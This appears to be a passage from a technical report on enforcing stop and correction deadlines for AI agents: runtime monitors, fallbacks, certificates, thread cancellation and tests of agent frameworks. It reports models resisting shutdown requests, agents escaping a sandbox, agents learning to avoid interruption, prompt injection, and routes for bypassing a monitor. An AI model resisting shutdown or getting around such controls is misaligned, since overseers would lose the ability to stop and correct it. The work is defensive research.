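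Schneider describes such monitors as simple machines that change state as the program runs. In one of his examples, the monitor stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor for stop orders needs just two states. In the "running" state it permits every tool call, and a stop order moves it to the "stopped" state, where it permits none.

This monitor enforces a rule that nobody can check in advance for every program. In 2006, Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Schneider showed that a checker that must always give an answer before a program runs can enforce only decidable properties, while a monitor can also enforce "never do X" by refusing X when the program attempts it.

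Deadlines complicate enforcement. Schneider considers a rule that no user may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because the passage of time alone can violate it and a monitor cannot stop time. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by ending the program before it exceeds the limit.

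Basin et al. (2012) build this distinction into the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The tick of a clock belongs to the latter. A rule is enforceable only if no unpreventable event can turn a record that complies so far into a violation. The result is different for two promises that the refund vendor might make:

- "No refund leaves more than five seconds after a stop order." The violation would be the sending of a refund, which the monitor can block, so this promise is enforceable.
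- "Five seconds after a stop order, the worker has marked every open refund as completed or cancelled." The violation would be the clock reaching five seconds while a record is still open. The monitor can't prevent that, and ending the worker would only ensure that the record stays open.

A deadline makes a promise to stop refutable, but enforcing the promise requires a monitor that can bring about the safe state by itself. If doing so takes at most d seconds, the monitor must begin no later than T − d seconds after the stop order. Some monitors can also insert actions of their own, so one could close the open records in the worker's place. But then its clean-up code needs a proven time limit, and may have to call the same slow payment server that delayed the worker.

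### Keeping the stop path out of reach

Schneider's monitors work only if they can end the program, can observe all its relevant steps, and are safe from its interference. The second condition requires complete mediation, meaning that every action with an outside effect must pass through the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule must cover them all. If a refund worker can read the payment service's key from a file, it can write a script that issues refunds without going through the harness, and a monitor inside the harness will not detect them. An external gate or expiring permissions can close this route.

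The mechanism for stopping an agent must not depend on the agent's cooperation, since each of the seven models in *ShutdownMod* failed to comply with shutdown requests in at least one scenario. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own harness, including the code that handles stop orders. That code should therefore run in a separate process, under an account the agent cannot access.

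Even then, the separation has to hold against an agent that looks for flaws in it. In the July 2026 incident, agents broke out of a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. A correct timer would still have ended every process on its own machine on time, but it could not have stopped what the agents were running elsewhere. A small kernel with proven access control makes such an escape less likely, but the vendor also has to block all the agent's other routes out, including access to the cloud account that can start new machines.

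### Switching to a simple fallback

Some systems can't simply stop. A moving vehicle, for example, keeps rolling if its controller stops running. Engineers of aircraft and other machines handle this with run-time assurance. A well-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It lets a complex, unverified controller run the machine as long as a simple, verified fallback could still keep the machine safe. A verified monitor checks this continually and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still do so.

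Suppose an AI drives a delivery vehicle at up to 10 metres per second, the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor needs up to 0.1 seconds to notice an obstacle and switch. The distance required to stop is

$$10 \times 0.1 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 11\ \text{metres}$$

The monitor therefore has to switch while the obstacle is still at least 11 metres away. If switching could take 0.5 seconds, the distance would be 15 metres, so a longer worst-case execution time reduces what the AI may do. The proof covers the monitor, the brakes and the sensors, but not the neural network.

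For a refund agent, the fallback might be to pass all open cases to staff. Deciding when to switch to it is harder, because no equation gives how close a series of tool calls is to a harmful outcome.

### A certificate for tool calls

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, try to compute something like this distance from logs. They place a filter between an agent and its tools. The filter permits only certain calls in each situation, but it always permits HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. The certificate is an upper limit on the probability that the agent does irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls.

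A transcript can grow without limit, so the method replaces it with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent has permission to write. This leaves finitely many states. The method then uses logs to estimate how often each call leads from one state to another, with a margin of error. For example, with 4,000 observations of each of 50 combinations of state and call, and two possible outcomes for each, the margin is about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the logs contain too few observations of a combination, the method assumes that any outcome an engineer has listed as possible could have a probability as high as 100%.

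The certificate then takes the worst case over everything that remains open:

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

$V_k(s)$ is an upper bound on the probability of harm within k calls from state s. The formula assumes that the agent picks the worst permitted call a and that outcomes follow the worst probabilities q consistent with the logs. V is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. It is also 0 when no calls are left and no harm has happened. Because the formula assumes the worst choice of calls, the certificate holds for any agent behind the filter, and the vendor can replace the language model without a new certificate.

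Baheri and Wei first tested this on a grid of 49 cells, where they could compute the true risk. One filter had a certified risk of 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. Across 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. But the filter blocked about half of all moves, partly because the method discards some of the data to keep the statistics valid.

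They then built a small file system in which an agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a production file. The agent could cause harm by changing access rights too early, or by deleting a file and then sending data out. The 4,000 logged tasks contained neither sequence. One filter treated the logged frequencies as exact and therefore certified zero risk, but with that filter in place an adversarial agent did harm in all 200 repetitions. Their own filter prevented all harm while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations.

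The same filter also controlled language models, which faced a hidden instruction to delete and send out files in 39 of 150 tasks each. These are the results for the scripted agent that had produced the logs and for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model without random variation in its answers:

| Agent | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
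| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the filter because a blocked call made it go back for the confirmation it had skipped. Seven agents completed 1,050 tasks behind the filter without harm. For each agent alone, 150 tasks without harm show with 95% confidence only that its rate of harm is below 2%. The models were also small and older, and were tested in a file system with six kinds of call.

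The certificate assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next. If they don't, and the outcome probabilities for a given state and call can differ by up to η depending on the history, the risk may rise by up to Tη/2 over T calls. With ten calls and a risk budget of 5%, η would have to be 0.01 or less even if the certified risk were zero. In the file system, the largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured was 0.08. Chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.20, so they found no sign of a real dependence on history, but data this noisy also can't confirm that η is 0.01 or less. Their test did detect the gap when they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, though they stress that passing the test never certifies that the chosen facts are sufficient.

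The certificate counts calls, not seconds, so a bounded-time guarantee also needs a time limit on each call. In the model, only one call runs at a time. If the refund agent's eight workers each needed three yes-or-no facts of their own, those facts would have 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible combinations, far more than ordinary logs could cover.

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT always leads to a safe state if no harm has happened yet. A filter that permits only HALT therefore always gets a certificate of zero risk, and they call such a filter "safe and useless". The assumption holds by construction in their file system. But if an agent has just captured a payment and not yet recorded it, halting could cause harm, and the certificate would not include that risk.

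## Whether a halted system is in a safe state, and what correction adds

A thread that stops at the wrong moment can damage data that other threads in the same program rely on, much as halting between capturing a payment and recording it can cause harm.

### A transfer stopped halfway

Suppose the refund agent keeps two balances in shared memory, 100 euros for the shop and 50 for a customer. A worker moves 30 euros from one to the other:

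1. It takes the ledger lock.
2. It reduces the shop's balance to 70.
3. It raises the customer's balance to 80.
4. It releases the lock.

Between steps 2 and 3, the balances add up to 120 euros instead of 150. Other workers normally don't read these balances, because they have to wait for the lock. But if something kills the worker holding the lock at that moment and the lock stays taken, every worker that needs the ledger waits forever. If the lock becomes free, the next worker reads balances that are 30 euros short.

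Java used to have a command, Thread.stop, that halted a thread and freed the locks it held. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), from the project that develops Java, calls the command "inherently unsafe" because other threads could then use data that the halted thread had only partly changed. The resulting errors might appear only hours or days later, and nothing warned the user. A programmer could in theory catch the exception that Thread.stop raised and repair the data, but the exception could arrive at almost any instruction, and a second one could arrive during the repair. Java's developers began advising against the command in 1998, and OpenJDK's *Release Note* records that they removed it in version 26.

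Killing the whole process avoids part of the problem, because the balances in memory disappear along with every thread that could have read them. But data outside the process remains, so a database could still contain only the first of the two changes.

### Waiting for a safe point

OpenJDK recommends that a thread regularly check a variable and finish in an orderly way once the variable signals a stop. The interrupt command can wake a thread that is waiting. Neither method works for every thread, and OpenJDK adds that a waiting thread that doesn't respond to an interrupt wouldn't have responded to Thread.stop either.

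If workers check for a stop request only at safe points, where they have left no data half-changed, a stop always leaves the data consistent. The system then takes as long to stop as the slowest worker takes to reach a safe point. If seven workers reach one within 10 milliseconds and the eighth needs 3 seconds, the system needs 3 seconds to stop.

Languages that reclaim unused memory automatically have long had this problem, because they sometimes have to pause all threads to do so. BellSoft's *Debugging and optimization* warns that a single thread unable to reach a safe point effectively freezes the whole Java system. In Go, threads could originally pause only at certain function calls, so a long loop without such calls held up all the other threads. Clements (2019), in *Proposal*, reports that some programs froze completely, for instance when one thread kept checking a value and so prevented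 another from ever setting it.

More frequent checks shorten the wait but slow the program down. Adding a check to every loop in Go made a large set of test programs 7.8% slower on average. Clements therefore proposed interrupting threads at almost any point. If a thread is at an unsafe point, the system lets it continue and tries again later. This usually shortens the wait, but it sets no limit on the number of attempts. *Stop and go* (2015) examined the same choice in Java, where test programs ran about 100 million checks per second. The checks took up between almost nothing and 2.5% of running time, depending on the design, and the designs trade off this overhead against the longest wait.

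### Postponing a forced stop

The language Haskell lets one thread force another to stop, but allows the second thread to postpone this while it is changing shared data. Marlow, Peyton Jones and colleagues (2001), in *Asynchronous Exceptions in Haskell*, describe how it works. The stop arrives as an exception, and the programmer can mark parts of the code as masked, which means that exceptions have to wait. For the transfer, the worker would proceed as follows:

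1. It enters a masked part and takes the ledger lock together with the old balances.
2. It lifts the mask while it calculates the new balances. If an exception arrives now, the worker puts the old balances back and releases the lock.
3. It masks exceptions again, stores both new balances and releases the lock.

*Killing Threads Considered Dangerous* points out that under a simple form of masking, a thread that shields itself from being killed and then waits for something may wait forever, and nobody can stop it. Haskell therefore lets a masked thread receive an exception while it waits for a lock, but not once it has the lock.

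The data stay consistent, but the stop has no firm deadline. Marlow (2006), in *asynchronous exceptions*, writes that the only possible guarantee is that an exception isn't delayed indefinitely unless the thread stays masked. A thread written to avoid being stopped can stay masked, and Marlow and colleagues say their design does not deal with such threads. The documentation of Haskell's *Control.Exception* also does not guarantee prompt delivery. A thread can receive an exception only when it requests memory, so loops that never request memory cannot be interrupted, and a call to code in another language normally has to finish before the thread can receive an exception. A vendor who wanted a deadline would need a time limit for every masked section, every such loop and every such call.

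A forced stop has a firm deadline but leaves the data in an uncertain state. The data stays in a known state if workers are allowed to stop cooperatively, with no firm limit on how long that takes. Asking workers to stop and killing any still running after 4 seconds keeps the deadline, but those workers are also the most likely to be in the middle of an operation.

### Making a kill harmless

*Kill-Safe Synchronization Abstractions* (Flatt and Findler, 2004) presents a way to kill a thread immediately without damaging shared data. A separate manager thread controls the data, and worker threads access it only by sending requests to the manager. Killing a worker may suspend the manager but never destroys it, and the next worker to use the data resumes it. In the example, the manager might be suspended with balances of 70 and 50, then raise the second to 80 when another worker uses the ledger.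 Flatt and Findler used this method to repair a help system in which cancelling a click could corrupt a shared queue.

The method protects the workers that survive, so it is less suitable for stopping a whole system. If a stop order kills all the workers, no worker is left to wake the manager, and the transfer remains half done. If it kills only some of them, a surviving worker can wake the manager and cause a dead worker's transfer to go through. That would break a promise that no refund follows the stop order.

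Flatt and Findler also considered letting a thread finish a short protected piece of code before it dies, which would have given each kill a deadline. They dropped the idea because they could not find a definition of "time" that made sense to programmers. Limits in clock ticks or program steps were too sensitive to small changes in the code, and allowing only certain simple operations was too restrictive.

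Databases solve the problem with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Before a worker reduces the shop's balance, the database saves the old value of 100 in a log. If the worker dies before the transaction completes, a recovery program restores the old value from the log. Marlow recommends a similar method for shared memory, in which a thread prepares its changes privately and then publishes them all in one step.

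With transactions, the kernel can kill the workers at any moment, and the recovery program cleans up afterwards. This cleanup can also have a deadline. If each of the eight workers has one open transaction, a transaction changes at most 200 records, and restoring a record takes at most 1 millisecond, the recovery program needs at most 1.6 seconds. The recovery program should be separate from the agent because it has to work when the agent has stopped.

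The deadline is harder to meet if the two accounts are in different databases, because the transaction must take effect in both or in neither. In the usual procedure, called two-phase commit, each database first guarantees that it can make the changes, then waits for a coordinator to send the decision. If the stop order has killed the coordinator, the databases may have to wait until someone restarts it.

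### Actions that cannot be rolled back

A database can restore an old balance, but it can't unsend an email or recall money from a customer's bank. For such cases, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed compensating actions in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long task into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and give each step an action $C_i$ that makes up for it. If the task ends early, after step $j$, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

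$$T_1,\, T_2,\, \dots,\, T_j,\, C_j,\, \dots,\, C_2,\, C_1$$

The compensating action for a mistaken refund might be to charge the customer again, and for a mistaken email it might be to send a second one with an apology. These actions don't restore the earlier situation, because the customer has read the first email and may have spent the refund.

Compensation is also hard to complete by a deadline because it depends on other people's systems. The customer may have cancelled the card, or the payment service may be unavailable, so the program has to keep trying. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, a business that stops an agent that makes payments would first have to find out whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Even that may require an answer from an outside service.

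Compensating actions also have outside effects, so a stop order that forbids all outside effects forbids them too. The vendor has to decide beforehand which compensating actions the system may still take after a stop order, and a program other than the agent should carry them out.

### When a machine is still moving

A car takes time to reach a safe state even if its software reacts immediately. At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If braking starts half a second late, it needs 4.5 seconds and 50 metres.

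Suppose a wall is 30 metres ahead and the car has no room to swerve. Even with immediate braking, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second, and with the half-second delay it hits at about 14. Roboticists call a situation like this an inevitable collision state, because no available action avoids the collision. A stop order can still reduce the harm, but it comes too late to guarantee a safe outcome.

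A guarantee can therefore cover only the states from which the car can still stop safely in time. For a car at speed v, with a distance x to the nearest obstacle, a delay δ and a braking rate a, these are the states that satisfy

$$x \ge v\,\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta + \frac{v}{a} \le T$$

The first condition again requires enough free road for the delivery vehicle to stop, and the second requires it to stop before the deadline. With a deadline of 5 seconds, a delay of half a second and the same brakes as before, the second condition limits the speed to 22.5 metres per second. At that speed, the vehicle needs about 62 metres of free road to meet the first condition.

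Because a stop order can come at any moment, the car must always satisfy both conditions. A stop guarantee therefore limits how the car may drive in normal operation, and run-time assurance is one way to enforce those limits.

Sometimes stopping is the wrong response even though the car has time to do something safe. A traffic engineering text from the University of Idaho uses the term "choice point" for the last place from which a driver can stop safely at a traffic light. For the car with the delayed brakes, this point is 50 metres before the line. If the light changes when the car is 45 metres away, braking leaves it 5 metres past the line, possibly in the path of other traffic. If it drives on, it must travel 65 metres to clear the junction (45 to the line, 15 across the junction and 5 for its own length), which takes 3.25 seconds. Driving on is safer if the other traffic has to wait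 at least 4 seconds.

Similarly, when a software agent has just captured a payment, the quickest way to a safe state may be to finish recording it.

### Why the safe region is hard to calculate

Two short formulas describe the states from which the car can stop in time. Engineers describe more complicated machines as hybrid systems, which switch between modes, such as driving and braking, while quantities such as speed and position change continuously. No method can work out, for every such system, which states it can reach. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) examine for which hybrid systems reachability is decidable.

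Reachability is already undecidable for rectangular systems, in which each quantity changes at a rate between two fixed numbers that depend on the mode. In *Reachability analysis*, Mitra explains that the proof shows such a system can imitate any program with two counters, the kind that also makes reachability undecidable for reentrant locks. For example, a water tank can store the number n as a water level of $1/2^n$. To add 1, the system drains the tank at speed 2 while filling an empty tank at speed 1, and stops when the first tank is empty. The second tank then holds half as much as the first did. To subtract 1, the system drains at speed 1 and fills at speed 2.

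This imitation needs exact water levels, but reachability can remain undecidable even when small errors are allowed for. Henzinger and Raskin (2000) proved this for systems that cannot distinguish very similar runs. A deadline doesn't always make reachability decidable either. In 2011, Thomas Brihaye and colleagues proved that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular systems whose quantities never fall except when the system resets them, but undecidable if the quantities may both rise and fall.

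Some systems can also be checked without a deadline. Henzinger and colleagues give a method for rectangular systems that reset a quantity whenever its permitted rates change. The tanks don't meet this condition, because a tank keeps its water when it switches from filling to draining. A real car doesn't either, because it cannot reset its position when it starts to brake.

In practice, engineers use an over-approximation. They calculate a region that certainly contains every state the machine can reach in the next fraction of a second, use that region as the starting point for the following fraction, and continue until the deadline. If the region never touches an obstacle and ends within the safe states, the machine is safe. Shorter time steps can make the region more accurate but require more computation.

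Suppose the car's speed is between 19 and 21 metres per second, its brakes slow it at 4.5 to 5.5 metres per second squared, and the delay before braking is at most half a second. The car then needs between 33 and 59.5 metres to stop. An analysis that covers all these cases will classify an obstacle 55 metres ahead as too close, although the car would usually stop in time.

### A fallback manoeuvre that did harm

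All these calculations depend on a correct definition of the safe state. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when the definition does not fit the situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

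These facts come from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was designed to pull over after such a collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause further accidents. One camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout the manoeuvre, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

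Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. Pulling over faster or more reliably would not have helped. If a guarantee had defined the safe state as being stopped at the side of the road, the taxi would have had to drag the pedestrian to meet it. Whether the car was safe where it first stopped depended on what was underneath it, which the software had identified incorrectly.

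### Correction as a separate goal

An operator often wants to correct a system instead of just halting it. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point. They make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects. One of their examples is a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit. An operator can also change the AI model itself, for instance by retraining it or returning to an earlier version.

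If an agent learns from experience and loses rewards whenever someone interrupts it, repeated correction may teach it to avoid situations in which interruptions are likely. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for learning methods without this effect.

In their model, an interruption replaces the action the agent would have chosen with one from a separate policy, such as "go to the charging station and switch off". They call a learning method safely interruptible if the agent, despite the interruptions, eventually learns to act as well as possible for a world in which nobody will interrupt it.

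Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 one step after it starts a large refund, and 6 after a small one, but an operator interrupts half of the large refunds before the reward arrives. A method called Sarsa learns from the actions that really follow, so it values a large refund at about 5 and comes to prefer small ones. A method called Q-learning uses a different rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

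Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets the speed of learning and γ is the discount factor. The term with "max" uses the value of the best next action, even if an interruption prevented the agent from taking it. If γ is close to 1, Q-learning therefore values the large refund at about 10, which gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

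Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if there are finitely many situations, the agent can get from any one of them to any other, and it never stops trying out new actions. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change to its update rule makes it so. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. These proofs do not cover today's language models, which developers usually train with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions actually taken.

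The result sets no time limit. It describes what the agent eventually learns, without saying how long that takes. It treats an interruption as taking effect in a single step, and leaves open how long the separate policy needs to reach a safe state. The agent also has to keep exploring, so some interruptions must fail. In one version of the proof, the probability that an interruption fails on the n-th visit to a situation is $c/\sqrt{n}$, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 0.5, the probability is 5% on the hundredth visit and 0.5% on the ten-thousandth. An operator could make every interruption succeed, but the proof would then no longer apply.

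A further difficulty arises when several agents learn at the same time, because interrupting one changes what the others experience. In 2017, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and colleagues showed that agents that learn independently are not safely interruptible in general. Such agents can be made safely interruptible if they recognise when any of them has been interrupted and ignore what they experienced at that moment.

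### Which corrections can have a deadline

A correction can have a deadline if someone can specify its result in advance and every step towards it has a time limit. Pausing can meet these conditions, as stopping can, but a paused worker may still hold a lock or an unfinished payment, so the pause should come at a safe point. According to Gulf News, OpenAI has such a rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. A timer could enforce this rule, because nobody has to make a decision once the 30 minutes are over. An agent that makes 40 tool calls a second would make 72,000 in that time.

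Redirecting an agent differs from halting it because the agent may not follow the new instruction, even if the harness delivers it within a fixed time. The vendor can guarantee a redirection only as far as something outside the agent enforces it, for instance by blocking any tools the new task doesn't need.

Restoring an earlier version of the model can have a deadline. If the model's files take up 140 gigabytes and the servers can load at least 2 gigabytes a second, the old version is in memory within 70 seconds. That version may have the same fault, though. Retraining the model until it behaves well has no such limit, because nobody knows in advance how much training that will take, and tests can't prove that it has worked.

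The vendor can set a deadline for undoing effects that are confined to systems it controls. For other effects, it can make the weaker promise that within 60 seconds of a stop order, every open refund will be cancelled or appear on a list for staff. Putting a refund on the list requires only the shop's own database, so the vendor can prove a time limit for it. Getting the money back from a customer's bank may still take days or be impossible.

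## Whether a stop reaches every running part in time

The deadlines worked out so far assume that a stop order takes effect in every running part of a system. Khan tested this assumption on six open-source software frameworks for building agents and found violations in all of them. LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI run on Python, and LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

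### Four ways past a stop

Khan's test programs contain no language model. Ordinary functions stand in for the agent's steps, so chance plays no part, and each outside action writes a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation, so every test has a yes-or-no result. The tests looked for four failures:

- An action runs while approval is pending. Suppose one worker asks a person to approve a refund while a parallel worker emails the customer that the money is on its way. The agent has officially paused, but the email still goes out, and rejecting the refund can't bring it back.
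- An action repeats on resume. A worker charges a fee and then asks for approval of its next action. After the approval, the framework runs the whole step again from the start and charges the fee twice.
- An action lands after cancellation. The program that cancelled the run has already received confirmation when the refund goes out.
- An action lands after a timeout. The framework reports that a tool ran out of time, but the tool keeps running and completes its action later.

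| Framework | Runs during approval | Repeats on resume | Lands after cancellation | Lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | No |
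| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | Lands late, before the timeout report |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first failure occurred in all five frameworks that can request a person's approval before an action. These frameworks start the parallel branches of a step together, and an approval request suspends only the branch that made it. The other branches finish their part of the step before the framework returns control to any program that could pass on the person's answer, so even an instant rejection would come too late to stop them.

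To find out when this happens, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request and one to three outside actions. All 577 actions on parallel branches that were due in the same step as the request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch. LangGraph's pause therefore takes effect from the next step. Developers can avoid the failure by never putting an outside action in the same step as an approval request, but LangGraph does not enforce this.

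The frameworks differ most on timeouts. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the tool has finished, so the report is late, but the tool takes no further action after it.

### Why the same code stops in one language and not in another

Suppose a refund tool waits two seconds for a database and then sends the refund, and someone cancels the run during the wait. If the tool is a Python coroutine, a function that lets other work run while it waits, cancelling it raises an exception at the line where it is waiting. The tool then ends without sending the refund, unless it catches the exception and carries on.

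JavaScript has no way to interrupt a waiting function. Cancelling only sets a signal, which the function has to check. If it doesn't, the two-second wait finishes and the refund goes out. In Khan's tests, the same logic stopped cleanly in Python but acted after the cancellation in JavaScript.

Python has a similar problem with tools that run in their own thread. Cancelling ends the coroutine that is waiting for the thread's result, but Python has no command for killing the thread, so the thread keeps running and sends the refund. This happened in all five Python frameworks. An operator who presses Stop usually can't see which kind of tool is running.

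Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each completed step of a workflow so the workflow can continue after a crash. These records prevented repeated actions but did not make cancellation reliable. Temporal delivers a cancellation only when a tool reports that it is still working. A tool that sent regular reports stopped in time, but an otherwise identical tool that sent none completed its action after the cancellation.

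### How often an action slips through

The approval failure occurs only if a language model requests an action that needs approval and something else in the same turn. Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks that tend to produce this pattern, with 100 runs per task for each model. The pattern appeared in 215 of the 1,200 runs, and each time an action ran during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's chat model for none.

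These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks for their tendency to cause the failure. Khan also looked at τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, written by other researchers. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns in which they requested a change also contained a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of the 52 turns in which it requested any, and Claude never did.

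Whether a model requests several changes at once depends heavily on the task, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o operations with two independent changes, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also trigger simultaneous requests. A customer message with a planted instruction to issue a refund did so in 95 of 100 runs with GPT-4o and in none with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A shop's agent that normally works one step at a time may stop doing so when the shop switches models.

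Khan found 13 public reports by other people of repeated actions, actions that continued after a cancellation, and mishandling of several approval requests at once. None describes an action that ran while someone was still deciding on an approval request, so this failure, the most serious, is documented only in the tests. Users may not notice it, because the log of a rejected refund may not show that an email had already gone out.

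### A gate at the commit point

Khan argues that when an approval request suspends only one of a step's parallel branches, a designer has three choices. The designer can make the other branches wait, which gives up the benefit of parallelism, or let their actions go ahead, which is the failure to be avoided. The third choice is to send every action through a checkpoint that tracks approvals and cancellations.

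SoundGate, Khan's repair, is a checkpoint of this kind. It is a separate program outside the framework. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around the tool (22 lines in Python) sends SoundGate the identifier of the run, a key for the action, such as "refund for order 318", and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
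2. If this run has already had a release for the same key, refuse, so that the action doesn't repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. A thread that keeps running after a cancellation can still compute, but its request to send a refund now fails at the first rule. During a hold, other branches can keep reading data and planning. With SoundGate, no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs, and the gate also blocked every other violation the tests had found in the six frameworks.

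The evidence that SoundGate follows its own rules is partly proof and partly testing. Khan wrote a mathematical model of the rules and used a proof checker to show that they hold for any number of runs and actions. A model checker also searched all 74.8 million states of a version with four runs and three keys and found no violation. Another tool tested the program itself in three small scenarios, trying every order in which two threads could reach the gate.

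The only evidence that the program matches the model comes from tests. Khan ran both on the same 12 million random operations, and their results never differed. This gives 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than one in 4 million operations, as long as real operations resemble the random ones. The checks exposed two mistakes in earlier versions, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs do not cover the operating system, the network connection or the programming language's standard library.

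The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it delayed each change to the data by a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, and it refused no legitimate change. When it also saved each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash couldn't erase a cancellation, the median delay was roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds on Khan's computer.

### What the gate leaves open

SoundGate cannot withdraw a release. Khan acknowledges this for actions already under way at an outside service, but it also applies in the short gap between a refund's release and the moment a worker sends it. A cancellation during that gap comes too late, as it does for a worker that has just checked a stop flag. The proofs establish that the gate makes no late releases, but to rule out late refunds as well, the vendor needs a limit on the time from release to commit.

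The gate also does not guarantee when work will finish. A held refund can wait forever for a decision, and a cancelled tool can keep using the processor. Khan shows how to add a timer that rejects a held action after a set time. In a test with a half-second limit, the rejection took effect, and a later approval could not reverse it. But rejecting a refund on time does not guarantee that the shop's records will reach a safe state on time.

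A stop can reach every tool only if every tool is connected to the gate, a requirement called complete mediation. A tool that a developer forgets to connect acts without the gate's approval. Khan tried two ways of making Linux enforce the connection, both of which block a tool's process from reaching any network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error message and sends nothing. Other Linux restrictions can cover shared files and messages between programs on the same machine.

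A tool confined in this way can't contact the payment service even after a release, so a program on the gate's side has to send the refund. That program could check for a cancellation and send the refund while holding a single lock, which would close the gap between release and sending. Delivery of the refund to the payment service would still need a time limit.

The paper is a preprint by one author, who designed both the tests and the repair. It describes particular versions of frameworks that developers are still changing. The reported failures are easy to check, because the test programs are small and need no paid access to a model.

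### The same weakness in a separate harness

Joshi divides a stop into separate conditions and records which of them a home-built harness meets. The harness passed the tests for three. Once it accepts a stop, it starts no new tool or model request. It withdraws open approval requests, so a late click on "Allow" does nothing. It also stops any sub-agents and records who stopped them.

Two conditions remain open because a test run showed that the harness violates them. First, the harness should give the model only true information about the stop, but it reported a 30-second command as "aborted" and the command then finished its work. Second, the harness's process should run its closing routines and then end with the correct exit code, but it ended with the code for success.

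Timeouts could also fail to stop a running command. Joshi gave a command a three-second limit, and the harness reported that it had timed out, but the command ran to the end and held up the agent for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited. Killing the harness outright ended a running command in all three trials, although pressing Stop had not.

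The conditions that passed mostly prevent new work from starting, while the failures involve work that had already begun. This agrees with Khan's results for tools running on separate threads. On a single machine, the vendor can stop work already under way by having the operating system kill every process that a tool has started.

### Orders that may never arrive

Suppose the shop expands and runs its refund agent on 40 machines in several data centres. A stop order now has to travel over a network that can delay or lose it.

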